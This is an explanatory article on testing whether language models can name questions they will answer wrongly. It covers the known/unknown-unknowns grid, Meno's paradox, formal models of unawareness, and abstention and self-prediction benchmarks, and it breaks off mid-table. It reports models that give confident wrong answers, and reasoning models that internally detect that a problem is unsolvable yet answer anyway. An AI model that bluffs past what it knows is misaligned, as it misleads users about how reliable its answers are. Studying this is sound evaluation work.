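# Asking language models for questions they cannot answer, as a test of what they do not know they do not know

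## What it means not to know what one does not know

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece, and people mostly use it by asking it things. Developers find a model's errors by testing it, usually with questions that people chose, but people test for the weaknesses they have thought of. One easy way around this is a self-generated probe, a test whose questions come from the model being tested. The tester asks the model for questions it is likely to get wrong, or for questions to ask about a subject it has little information on, and hopes the list will reveal gaps nobody had thought to look for.

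Whether such a probe works depends a good deal on what counts as a gap. People usually call the gaps they hope to find "unknown unknowns", a phrase with two meanings that are easy to confuse.

### The four-way division

The phrase comes from a grid that US defence officials and contractors already used in part in the 1960s, and that Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, made famous at a press briefing in 2002. The grid crosses two yes-or-no questions: whether somebody has a piece of knowledge, and whether they are aware of how they stand with it. Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, give an example for each cell:

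| | Aware | Not aware |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the knowledge** | Known known: the boiling point of water | Unknown known: how to get one's own stomach to digest |
| **Lacks the knowledge** | Known unknown: how many planets the universe holds | Unknown unknown: how gravity works, before anyone had discovered it |

Blood groups were once something doctors did not know they did not know. They tried transfusions in the 1660s, but nobody described blood groups until around 1900. Before that, no doctor could have asked whether the donor's group matched the patient's, because nobody had the concept of a blood group. Gravity is a weaker example, because people wondered why things fall long before they had a good answer.

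To apply the grid to a language model, a tester needs a version of "aware" that can be observed. The working definition here is that a known unknown is a question the model cannot answer and, when asked, signals that it cannot answer. (Amayuelas and colleagues use the term for something else, questions that have no definitive answer for anybody.)

The "has the knowledge" side is also less simple than it looks. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, represents a piece of knowledge $k$ by the set $Q_k$ of question-and-answer pairs that express it, so that different wordings of one question all belong to the same $k$. A model lacks $k$ if it gives the right answer a probability below some threshold $\epsilon$ for every pair in the set:

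$$P(a \mid q) < \epsilon \quad \text{for all } (q,a) \in Q_k.$$

If a model answers a question correctly under some wordings but not others, it has the knowledge but the prompt doesn't reliably bring it out. The survey treats this as a form of unknown known. A wrong answer to a single wording is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

The survey leaves the fourth cell undefined because there has been too little work on it. Its formulas contain no term for awareness, and it puts everything the model lacks under known unknowns, including facts on which the model would be confidently wrong. *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2025) does define the cell, as the questions that a model answers correctly less often than a lower threshold. This is convenient for building training data, but it measures only accuracy, while the grid also depends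 on awareness. A model that declined every such question would seem to land in the same cell as one that bluffed.

### Confident errors and unconceived questions

In machine learning, an unknown unknown is usually a question that a model answers wrongly with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an image classifier whose training pictures show only black dogs, and only white and brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly in that data, so the classifier may learn to rely on colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It would then label a white dog a cat with high confidence. A tester who checks only the cases where the classifier is unsure will miss this error, so early searches for confident errors had to use correct labels from an outside source.

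The other sense, illustrated by the blood-group example, is that of an unconceived question, one the model would not produce or consider unless someone else raised it. Scientific modelling has the same problem. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) points out that if a physical system involves a phenomenon nobody has recognized, the simulation will have no component for it. The checks on the simulation cannot reveal the omission either, because the same people chose them with the same picture of the system in mind.

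The white dog is a confident error with nothing unconceived about it. "Cat or dog?" was the one question the classifier existed to answer.

To illustrate the reverse case, suppose someone asks a language model what to check before subletting a flat. It lists the deposit, the insurance and the inventory, but not whether the lease allows subletting. When asked directly, it correctly replies that many leases forbid subletting. The model has made no false statement, but the person may still breach the lease.

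*None too solid* (1993), an article on medical ignorance, lists "error" (what we think we know but do not) separately from unknown unknowns. The distinction matters here because the two need different tests. An answer key exposes a confident error only once somebody has asked the question, so it cannot reveal a question that nobody has thought of.

### Questions that nobody can answer

A model told to write questions it cannot answer can easily comply by writing questions that no one can answer, such as "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?" Such questions reveal nothing about that model in particular.

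That example comes from Amayuelas and colleagues, who had paid online workers write 3,437 questions without definite answers, each with a reason why the answer is unknown. They sort them into six categories, and for a tester the categories need different treatment:

- Questions about the future and about unsolved problems (is there a physical theory that explains everything?) have no answer key yet. The tester has to set them aside.
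- Controversial questions (how do you describe happiness?) and counterfactual ones (what if the United States had lost its war of independence?) mostly have no single right answer, so marking them measures agreement with the marker.
- Ambiguous questions, such as the exact weight of a watermelon, are ill-posed. Some become answerable once the tester adds the missing detail.
- Questions with a false assumption do have a correct response, which is to reject the assumption. A model that plays along has made a real mistake.

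The survey makes the same distinction formally. It calls knowledge that people have but the model lacks "model-specific" unknown knowledge, whereas for knowledge that nobody has, the set $Q_k$ is empty. Asking a model for questions it cannot answer is meant to find the model-specific kind.

Models often answer unanswerable questions, so a tester who doesn't filter these out of the list could wrongly count many of the answers as confident errors. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models of the time on 20 datasets, with questions that had unknown answers, missing details, false premises, subjective readings or outdated information. Extra training for step-by-step reasoning made the models worse at declining to answer, by 24% on average.

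An answer also doesn't prove that the model failed to detect that the question was unanswerable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models of that year carried internal information about whether a problem was solvable and still did not abstain. The definition of a known unknown given above depends on the model's output, so it excludes such cases. That seems right for a test based only on answers, but it means "unknown to the model" is shorthand for "not acknowledged in the model's output".

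### Ignorance and chance

A model's low confidence can have more than one source. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) explains this with Swedish lakes. Suppose a model writes that Vänern is the largest lake in Finland, and gave the word "Finland" a probability of 5%. There was one right answer, Sweden, and the model was unsure of it. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from ignorance and more knowledge would remove it. Now suppose the model writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes" and gave "lakes" 5%. The other 95% may have gone to "landscapes", "cities" and "people", which are also good continuations. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the variety in the text itself and no amount of training would remove it. The standard example outside text is a fair coin. Uncertainty about tomorrow's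 toss is aleatoric, because nobody can do better than 50%. If the toss has already happened and someone has written down the result, a 50% guess reflects epistemic uncertainty.

Telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart in practice is harder. Ahdritz and colleagues used a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth. When a small model was unsure of the next token (a word or a piece of one) and the larger model was nearly certain, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. Simple classifiers could predict these labels well from the small model's internal activations, even on kinds of text they had not been trained on. The researchers acknowledge that the large model also has gaps in its knowledge. When both models lack the relevant knowledge, the method attributes the uncertainty to chance.

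Some testers judge a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. If the model has generated a question with many acceptable answers, its answers will differ, and the disagreement is weak evidence of what it doesn't know.

### How the probe runs

With unanswerable questions out of the way, the test itself is a short procedure.

1. The tester prompts the model for a set number of questions that it expects to answer wrongly, and fixes the wording of the prompt beforehand.
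2. The model returns its list. The tester removes duplicates and questions without an answer, and records how many went.
3. The tester puts each remaining question to the same model in a fresh session, a new conversation in which the model doesn't see that it wrote the question.
4. Someone marks the answers against ground truth, meaning correct answers established independently of the model.
5. The same model answers a set of comparison questions, also in fresh sessions, which match the list in topic and apparent difficulty but which it did not nominate.

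The test uses a fresh session because a model may answer a question differently if its context includes its own remark that the question is a trap. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, took the same precaution when they asked 15 models to predict features of their own output, collecting the predictions in one session and the actual responses in another. They also asked each model to write a question it would probably fail, supply the correct answer, and explain why it would fail. A tester can keep the supplied answer but shouldn't use it for marking, because if the model is wrong about the subject, its answer key may well be wrong on the same point.

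Matching unanswerable questions with answerable ones takes the most work. Amayuelas and colleagues paired theirs with answerable questions from existing datasets, using a program that scores how similar two sentences are. This matches the questions by topic but does little to match them by difficulty, so a probe would probably also need people to rate how hard the questions in both sets are, without knowing which set is which.

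Two numbers come out. The hit rate is the share of self-written questions that the model then answers wrongly in a fresh session. The lift is the hit rate divided by the failure rate on the comparison questions:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{hit rate}}{\text{failure rate on matched questions}}.$$

A lift of 1 means the model's nominations were no better than questions of the same sort picked at random. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost made a similar comparison with human testers in *Beat the Machine*. They paid people to find web pages that a hate-speech classifier would get wrong. The classifier got 27% of the submissions wrong, compared with 9% of a sample drawn across its range of confidence. That would be a lift of 3, although they did not match the two sets of pages for difficulty.

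### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model nominates 50 questions and fails 12 of them, then fails 10 of 50 matched questions. Every question has an answer, so both wrong answers and refusals count as failures.

The model failed 12 of the 50 questions it nominated, a hit rate of 24%. By itself, this shows only that the model can produce questions that it sometimes fails. It isn't the model's general error rate, nor is it yet evidence of self-knowledge, because anyone who asks for hard questions will get some failures. The comparison rate of 20% provides a baseline, but it is only as good as the matching between the two sets of questions. If the comparison questions were easier, the results would wrongly suggest self-knowledge.

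The lift is 24/20 = 1.2. "Twenty per cent more failures" sounds like something, but it amounts to two extra questions. Treating the two sets as independent samples, the usual 95% interval for the difference between the rates is

$$0.04 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{50} + \frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{50}} \approx 0.04 \pm 0.16,$$

which runs from about -12 to +20 percentage points. The data are compatible with nominations that do clearly worse than blind picking, and also with nominations that double the failure rate. So the result does not show that the model can find its own weak spots, and it doesn't show that it can't. With the same two percentages, the interval would clear zero only at somewhat more than 800 questions in each set.

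In 9 of the 12 failures, the model declines to answer. Those are known unknowns, and a user who met one would get a warning. The other 3 are confident errors, so the rate of unknown unknowns in the machine-learning sense is 3 in 50, or 6%, compared with 24% for all failures.

Even the 6% needs its own baseline, because the overall lift of 1.2 doesn't separate confident errors from other failures. Suppose 6 of the 10 failures on the matched questions were confident errors. The lift for confident errors would then be 3/6 = 0.5, while the overall lift would still be 1.2. Compared with the matched set, the model's questions would include more that it declines to answer and fewer that it answers confidently but wrongly.

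None of these figures includes unconceived questions (those the model would never have raised), because the model wrote all 50 nominated questions itself. Some of the 50 may well be new to the tester, though.

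## Whether one can ask about something one is unaware of

If no question a model writes can count as unconceived, asking the model for unconceived questions seems self-defeating, because the model would disqualify each question by writing it.

### Meno's paradox

This objection goes back at least to Plato's dialogue *Meno*. Socrates has refuted Meno's repeated attempts to define virtue, and Meno asks how Socrates means to look for a thing when he has no idea what it is. The complaint soon becomes a dilemma. Someone who already knows a thing "has no need to enquire" into it, and someone who doesn't know it can't enquire, because he doesn't know what he would be enquiring about. *The Dilemma of Enquiry and Learning* (Petrie, 1981) is a book on education about this dilemma.

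Wilholt (2020), in *On Knowing What One Does Not Know*, treats a piece of ignorance as a question someone can't answer, rather than a true statement they don't know. To aim at a particular true statement, they would already have to know it. Someone can ask where their keys are, but they can't sensibly say "my keys are on the dining table, and I don't know that they are". According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Nicholas Rescher drew the same contrast in *Ignorance*: one can name a question one can't answer, but it is self-contradictory to name a truth one is ignorant of.

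This rescues known unknowns from the paradox, but only for people who have got as far as the question. Wilholt draws on the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, whose essays appeared as *On What We Know We Don't Know* in 1992, to list what it takes to be consciously ignorant about a question:

- The person understands the question and has it in mind.
- The person doesn't know a correct answer.
- The question has a correct answer.
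- The person believes that they don't know it.
- The person believes that the question has one.

Columbus asked how far Japan was from the Canary Islands and thought he knew. The true distance was almost five times his figure. He could ask the question but didn't realize that he didn't know the answer, so his mistake was a confident error in the terms used here. Stone Age people didn't know how clouds affect the climate and couldn't have asked, so for them the question was unconceived.

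In Plato's Meno, Socrates asks a slave boy how to double the area of a square, and the boy confidently gives a wrong answer. Socrates then gets him to see that it is wrong, which turns the error into a known unknown. The boy could make the mistake because Socrates had supplied the question, but a person can also make a confident error on a question he supplied himself, as Columbus did.

Unconceived questions also differ in how hard they are to think of. Wilholt imagines a physicist of Aristotle's school who has never taken an interest in insects and wrongly believes that mayflies have four legs. He could discover his ignorance by looking at a mayfly. It would be far harder for him to ask what force keeps the planets in their orbits, because in his physics heavenly bodies move in circles by nature and need no force. Wilholt calls this kind of ignorance "thoroughly opaque". The question in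 the earlier example, whether the lease allows subletting, is much easier to think of, because the model had all the concepts it needed to ask it, even though it left it out.

Bromberger was more concerned with answers that people can't conceive, and Wilholt illustrates this with the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier. Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory didn't explain. Le Verrier thought an unseen planet was a good candidate for the cause, and he searched for one. He could ask what caused the shift, but he couldn't think of the correct explanation because it needed general relativity, which nobody had yet formulated. A model could likewise write a question whose answer it would never produce.

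### How much one must know to ask

In *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough to Know What Is Not Known*, Miyake and Norman (1978) tested how the number of questions people ask depends on what they already know. They had noticed that at a programming seminar meant for beginners, the beginners asked few questions and the experts dominated the discussion. They predicted that people would ask the most questions when their knowledge roughly matched the level of the material.

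They recruited 60 undergraduates who knew nothing about computers and taught half of them three commands of a text editor. Everyone then read a manual for a different editor, NED, and asked their questions aloud. Half of each group read an easy manual that began with concrete examples, and the other half read a technical one that began with abstractions. The experimenter answered none of the questions during this task. The table gives the mean number of questions per student.

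| | Easy manual | Hard manual |
|---|---|---|
| **Novices** | 20.9 | 16.2 |
| **Trained students** | 6.5 | 19.1 |

The results match Miyake and Norman's prediction, but the evidence is weaker for the hard manual. On the easy manual, the novices asked about three times as many questions as the trained students. On the hard manual, the trained students asked only 3 more questions than the novices on average, with a standard deviation of about 10 in each group. That difference became statistically significant once Miyake and Norman adjusted for how talkative each student was, measured by the number of questions the student asked while learning an unfamiliar board game.

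Norman later credited Miyake with the idea and the work, and joked that anyone who had read the title had no need to read the paper. But the title overstates the result, because novices with the hard manual still asked 16 questions each. Knowing too little reduced their questions without stopping them, probably because they could ask about whatever they read in the manual. Anyone who has just read the word "NED", for example, can easily ask what it stands for. The study also counted questions without checking whether they exposed the gaps that mattered, and a tester needs both measures.

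### The proof that unawareness is impossible

Economists have tried to define unawareness exactly, because people write contracts that fail to cover what they didn't foresee. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who is having a house built and never considers that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants. He doesn't know about the regulations, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know about them.

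In a footnote, they explain what they mean by "unaware". A doctor fifty years earlier was unaware of AIDS because the possibility of such a disease had not occurred to her. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know. So in their sense, a person is unaware when a question has not occurred to her, and asking her the question ends her unawareness.

The standard model lists every way the world could be. Each is a state, and $\Omega$ is the set of all of them. An event $E$ is the set of states in which some statement is true, such as "regulations forbid the driveway". $K(E)$ is the set of states in which the agent knows $E$, $U(E)$ is the set in which the agent is unaware of $E$, and $\neg$ in front of a set means all the other states. Dekel and colleagues require three things of unawareness:

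- **Plausibility:** $U(E) \subseteq \neg K(E) \cap \neg K(\neg K(E))$. An agent who is unaware of $E$ doesn't know $E$, and doesn't know that they don't know it.
- **KU introspection:** $K(U(E)) = \emptyset$. The agent never knows that they are unaware of this particular $E$.
- **AU introspection:** $U(E) \subseteq U(U(E))$. An agent who is unaware of $E$ is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Standard models usually add necessitation, $K(\Omega) = \Omega$, which means the agent knows whatever is true in every state, such as "either it is raining or it isn't".

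If the man is unaware of the regulations, then by AU introspection he is also unaware of being unaware of them. Plausibility applies to this second unawareness too, so he doesn't know that he doesn't know that he is unaware of the regulations.

Now take the statement "he does not know that he is unaware of the regulations". KU introspection makes it true in every state, so by necessitation he knows it. But the previous step showed that he doesn't. The contradiction means that he can't have been unaware of the regulations in the first place. In symbols,

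$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E))) = \neg K(\Omega) = \emptyset.$$

Dekel and colleagues conclude that the model is wrong, since people plainly are unaware of things. Dropping necessitation isn't enough, because another usual assumption, monotonicity, causes similar trouble. Monotonicity means that an agent who knows something also knows whatever follows from it. Under that assumption, an agent who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing.

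They attribute the problem to using the same states both to describe the world for the economist and to describe it as the agent sees it. In the man's picture of the world, the statement about regulations should be neither true nor false, because it doesn't occur there. In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) later built a more general state space that does allow unawareness, for several people at once.

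Some researchers don't accept that standard models must be abandoned. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that necessitation can't count against them, because the knowledge of an agent who is really unaware of something violates it anyway. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and finds no reason why standard models should fail for two of them.

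The theorem threatens the probe less than its title suggests. It assumes rather than proves, through KU introspection, that an agent can't name what they are unaware of. The proof shows that the three requirements are inconsistent with an agent who knows every necessary truth. Anyone who thinks the probe must fail has to defend KU introspection.

### Knowing that something is missing

There is a good case for that assumption, but only as it applies to naming a particular gap. Dekel and colleagues allow that a person may well know that they are unaware of something. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, built a logic that can express this. In one of their examples, a family doctor refers a patient to a cancer specialist. The doctor knows that the specialist is aware of things that could help, but probably can't say what they are.

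Their logic gives each agent $i$ a set of sentences that the agent is aware of in each state. $A_i\varphi$ means that the sentence $\varphi$ is in the set. $K_i\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true in every state the agent considers possible, whether or not the agent has ever thought of it. Explicit knowledge, $X_i\varphi$, requires both. They then add the symbol $\exists x$, "there is some sentence $x$", and the result depends on where it goes:

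$$X_i(\exists x\, \neg A_i x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exists x\, X_i(\neg A_i x).$$

The left formula means the agent knows there is some sentence they are unaware of. The right formula means there is a particular sentence that the agent knows they are unaware of. The doctor satisfies only the left formula.

The right-hand formula fails under the natural assumption that anyone aware of a sentence is also aware of the sentences inside it. To know explicitly "I am unaware of $q$", the agent must be aware of that sentence, which contains $q$. The agent is then aware of $q$, so the sentence is false, and Meno's difficulty holds in this case only.

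Halpern and Rêgo also give an example of an investor and a broker. Amazon is about to announce a huge rise in earnings, and only the broker is aware of this. The investor's set of sentences doesn't include the announcement, but it includes "there is something the broker is aware of and I am not". That sentence is true in the only state the investor considers possible, so he explicitly knows it. Knowing it doesn't tell him what to trade, but it is a reason to let the broker manage the money.

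### What follows for a language model

None of these works is about language models, so applying their arguments to a test in which the model writes its own questions is an inference rather than a published finding.

The objection has little force for confident errors, because a model can write a question without knowing the answer. It can write "How far is Japan from the Canary Islands?" in one session, using familiar words in a familiar pattern, and confidently give a wrong figure in another. Even when the prompt asks for questions the model predicts it will get wrong, as some experiments do, a fresh session can produce a confident answer to a question the model had just marked as one it could not answer. This would look like holding contradictory beliefs in a person, but in a model it means that different contexts led to different outputs. The answer in the fresh session determines the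 probe's result.

Unconceived questions are harder. But the objection assumes that raising a question once makes one aware of it from then on, which is true of people and often false of models. A person who thinks of checking the lease will probably remember it tomorrow, but writing the question doesn't change a model that has no memory across conversations and isn't retrained. The next user who asks what to check before subletting may still get a list that omits the lease.

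So "would not produce" has to mean "would not produce in response to a given prompt". The tester could ask the ordinary subletting question 100 times in separate sessions and find that no answer mentions permission to sublet. A different prompt, perhaps "what do tenants most often regret not asking?", might elicit the question immediately. Even though the model was able to produce the question all along, it is useful to learn that it reliably omits it when people ask in the usual way.

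The program that runs the model also affects what comes out. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score $z_i$, and the program usually picks one at random with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If the usual first word of a question scores 5 points more than an unusual one, the usual word is about 148 times as likely to be drawn at $T = 1$ but only about 12 times as likely at $T = 2$. Many programs also discard the lowest-ranked tokens before drawing, so the model cannot produce a wording that needs one of them, however many times it is run. A question can therefore be missing from a list because of a setting rather than because of what the model has learned. Raising the temperature also produces more nonsense for the tester to throw away.

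Better prompts help only up to a point. If the tester asks "what permissions does a tenant need before subletting?" and the model brings up the lease, the model has only filled in a detail, because the tester had already thought of permissions. To credit the model with an unconceived question, the tester would have to use a prompt that doesn't hint at the answer, such as one about regrets in general.

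A model can also say that its list is probably incomplete, which is the kind of knowledge the doctor had. This is worthless as a test item because it is true of nearly every list and gives the tester nothing to mark. The doctor's knowledge was useful because it came with a referral. A tester could ask the model for a referral too, such as which profession or document would be likely to add something to a checklist for subletting. If the model names a housing lawyer, the tester can show the checklist to one and ask what is missing, even though the model hasn't supplied a question with an answer key.

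## How well models judge their limits when the question is given

A model should find it easier to recognise a question it cannot answer than to write one, because writing one means coming up with the question as well as deciding whether it can answer it. If models often fail to recognise such questions, the lists they write will probably miss much of what they get wrong.

An early test of this used questions nobody can answer. For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) built a collection called SelfAware, which mixes 1,032 such questions from sites such as Quora, including "Are we alone in the universe?", with 2,337 answerable questions on similar subjects. A program checked each response for wording close to stock phrases for uncertainty. Each model's score was its F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions the model flags with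 the share of its flags that are correct. GPT-4 scored 75.47% on a sample of 100 questions, and two volunteers averaged 84.93%.

A model can do well on this test by learning what unanswerable questions look like, without knowing anything about its own gaps. The F1 score even penalizes a model for admitting those gaps. GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of the answerable questions correctly, so "I don't know" would have been an accurate response to many of those it got wrong, but the score counts that response as a mistake.

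### The Epistemic Honesty Quotient

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, wrote a set of 3,000 questions in which the gap usually lies with the model or with the text in front of it. There are 750 in each of four categories:

- **Fabricated entities:** people, places, organisations, works and scientific concepts that don't exist.
- **Events after the cutoff:** things that happened after the model's training data ends.
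- **Obscure real facts:** facts about culture, geography, history, science and sport that have a source but seldom appear in print.
- **Withheld values:** a short document in which a redaction mark covers one value, with a question asking for that value.

They asked every model the same 3,000 questions in August 2026, with search and other tools switched off, and discarded any response for which the provider reported step-by-step reasoning. The main analysis covers fourteen models, from GPT-4o mini to Claude 5 Sonnet. It excludes some newer models because their reasoning could not be turned off, so the results may not carry over to models that reason before they answer.

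A program sorted each response into one of four kinds. The model could decline, give a hedged answer, give a correct answer without hedging, or give a wrong answer without hedging. The last kind is close to a confident error, although the program judged it by the wording and ignored any confidence figure the model gave. If $C$ is the number of unhedged correct answers, $W$ the number of unhedged wrong ones and $n$ the number of responses, the first two scores are

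$$\text{EHQ}_1 = 1 - \frac{C + W}{n}, \qquad \text{EHQ}_2 = 1 - \frac{W}{n}.$$

The first figure is the share of questions the model held back from answering, and the second is the share on which it said nothing plainly false.

The third score measures calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. After each answer, the researchers asked the model for its confidence from 0 to 100. They sorted the unhedged answers into ten bands of confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. $\text{EHQ}_3$ is 1 minus the average gap, with larger bands counting for more. A model that says 90% and is right 60% of the time has a gap of 0.3 in that band. The overall quotient is a weighted sum:

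$$\text{EHQ} = 0.30\,\text{EHQ}_1 + 0.45\,\text{EHQ}_2 + 0.25\,\text{EHQ}_3.$$

The weights reflect a judgement by Şenol and colleagues that a plain falsehood does the most harm.

Claude 5 Sonnet had the highest quotient, 0.81. It held back on 74% of the questions, answered 10% correctly and gave unhedged wrong answers to the remaining 16%. GPT-4o mini had the lowest, 0.31, and by the program's count it gave unhedged wrong answers to 65%. The newer model scored higher than its predecessor in all four families that allowed a comparison, by 0.05 on average, but four pairs are too few to establish a trend.

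The program that sorted the responses was unreliable. Two people independently sorted a sample of 560 and agreed closely with each other, but much less closely with the program. In that sample, the program's estimate of how often models held back was about 14 percentage points too low, and the error was smaller for the Claude models than for the others, so the true gap between the best and worst models is probably smaller than the measured one. The ranking was more reliable, since with the human labels the four Claude models stayed in the top four places and no model moved by more than three.

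Low scores could also mean that a model can't read a document or follow a question. To check this, the researchers put the missing values back into 259 of the documents and asked again. The models had declined to answer 96.6% of the time when the values were missing, and they answered 99.2% of the questions correctly once the values were restored, so they weren't refusing every question about a document. GPT-5.4-mini answered all 259 correctly but still came twelfth of fourteen on the full quotient. The other three categories don't have this control, so a model that declines a question about an obscure fact may be declining anything that sounds obscure.

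### Why obscure facts were the hardest

The models did best on withheld values, with a mean quotient of 0.679, and worst on obscure real facts, with 0.395. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause of this difference, so any explanation is an inference.

Questions in the other categories often contain a sign that something is missing, such as a redaction mark, a recent date that can indicate an event after the cutoff, or the unfamiliar name of a made-up institute. A question about an obscure fact looks like any other question. If someone asks which river runs through a certain small town, a model may have learned enough about the region to name a real river nearby, but the wording doesn't show whether the model has learned about that town. The model will sometimes be right. Across all fourteen models, 23.6% of the responses to questions about obscure facts were unhedged and correct, compared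 with 4.8% for events after the cutoff.

The score is low partly because $\text{EHQ}_1$ counts every unhedged answer as a failure to hold back, even a correct one, so a model loses 0.30 points for each obscure fact it knows. Removing that penalty would raise the category's mean by about $0.30 \times 0.236 \approx 0.07$, to roughly 0.47, which is still far below the score for withheld values.

This category matters most for a self-generated probe, because it comes closest to the model-specific gaps that the tester is looking for.

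Şenol and colleagues also told the models to report a confidence of 0 if they gave no real answer. Depending on the model, between 7% and 80% of refusals came with a 0. Some models often reported figures such as 0.95 instead, perhaps to express confidence in the decision to decline. The same confusion could arise when a tester asks a model to rate its chance of failing each question it has listed.

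### Asking in a separate dialogue

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a task on knowledge boundaries, one of 15 tasks given to 18 models from 2024 and 2025. The model first answers a question. In a separate dialogue, it gets the same question again and answers yes or no to whether it can answer correctly. The dialogues are separate because an answer the model has just written might influence what it says about its own ability. The task uses 453 expert-level questions, 198 from the science test GPQA-Diamond and 255 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The researchers repeated the procedure five times for each question.

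The model earns a point when it says yes and its answer was right, or says no and its answer was wrong:

$$s = \frac{\#(\text{right, yes}) + \#(\text{wrong, no})}{\#(\text{all})}.$$

A wrong answer with a "no" is a known unknown, as defined earlier, and one with a "yes" may be a confident error. A yes alone doesn't show how confident the model was.

The score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model was right. A model that gets 30% of the questions right and says no every time scores 70 out of 100, even though it gives every question the same response. Choosing yes or no by coin toss would score 50 on average, whatever the model's accuracy. Li and colleagues give a random baseline of 20.2 for the task, which is hard to reconcile with their formula, so beating that baseline means little.

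The benchmark also has a smaller version for comparing models with people. Its only task from the "self-awareness" group is knowledge boundaries, so the models' scores for that group should be their scores on this task. They range from 29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 63 for o4-mini, with a median of about 49, almost exactly what random guessing would get. These scores are rough because they are based on only 15 questions. But they give little sign that, for typical models of 2024 and 2025, the answer to a separate yes-or-no question helps much in predicting which hard questions the model will fail.

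### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

A model that correctly predicts it can't answer a question may be relying on signs that the question is hard rather than on knowledge about itself. Another model could detect those signs just as well. Researchers who ask a model for questions it can't answer usually hope it has information about its own weaknesses that other models lack.

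Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this with two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. They had both models answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and recorded which answers were right. They then trained each model to predict whether its own answers would be right and, in a separate run, whether the other model's would be. They used about 10,000 of these records for training and about 3,500 other questions for testing. In one version the predictor saw only the question, and in another it also saw the answer.

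If models have private information, each should be the better predictor of its own results. The table shows the AUROC, which is the chance that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Predictor | Model being predicted | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
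| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen was the better predictor in every comparison, even when predicting Llama's results. Its lead was large when the predictors were given the answers, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers. The two models were close when they were given only the question.

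Models show no consistent advantage in predicting themselves. When the predictors see only the question, Qwen leads by 0.031 in predicting itself and by 0.006 in predicting Llama, which could reflect a little private information. When they also see the answers, Qwen's lead is smaller for itself (0.054) than for Llama (0.087).

Accuracy shows the same pattern but is less informative here. Llama predicted its own results from the question alone with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Llama gets about 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting a correct answer would be about as accurate as either model's predictions.

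Training might have hidden some private knowledge, so the researchers also compared five smaller models without training them. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five. It predicted Mistral-7B's results with an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.633 when Mistral-7B predicted its own.

Xiao and colleagues showed Llama3-70B its own answers, asked whether each was correct, and measured the probability it gave to "yes". The AUROC was 0.584, not far above chance. The same model reached 0.788 after training on its record of right and wrong answers. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, reached 0.849 on Llama's answers after training on the records of eight models. Asking without training therefore separated right answers from wrong ones much less well than training on past results did, and a tester who prompts a model for a list of likely failures is also asking without training.

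These experiments tested models from 2025 and earlier, mostly on questions with known answers. The models predicted their own errors no better than an outsider could, but this doesn't show that they lack all self-knowledge.

### Reading a coming failure from activations

Other evidence seems to favour self-knowledge, because a model's internal state can predict a failure before the model has written a word.

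As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. By the end of the prompt, these numbers can reflect the whole question. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, recorded the activations at that point for many maths and coding problems, and then recorded whether the model solved each problem. They used the records to train a linear probe, a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

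$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ a constant and $p$ the predicted chance of success. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to fit the predictions to the recorded results, with a penalty on large weights. The researchers also tried different layers and different positions among the last few tokens, and kept whichever worked best in cross-validation (training on part of the records and checking against the rest). The trained probe then makes predictions for new problems. Because it can only weigh and add, a good prediction means that the information was present in the activations in a fairly accessible form.

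The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025 with three levels of reasoning effort. The figures are averages over three sets of maths problems, and the model's answer to each problem was the most common of five attempts. The last column is for a classifier whose only input was which words the problem contained.

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | AUROC of linear probe | AUROC from words alone |
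|---|---|---|---|
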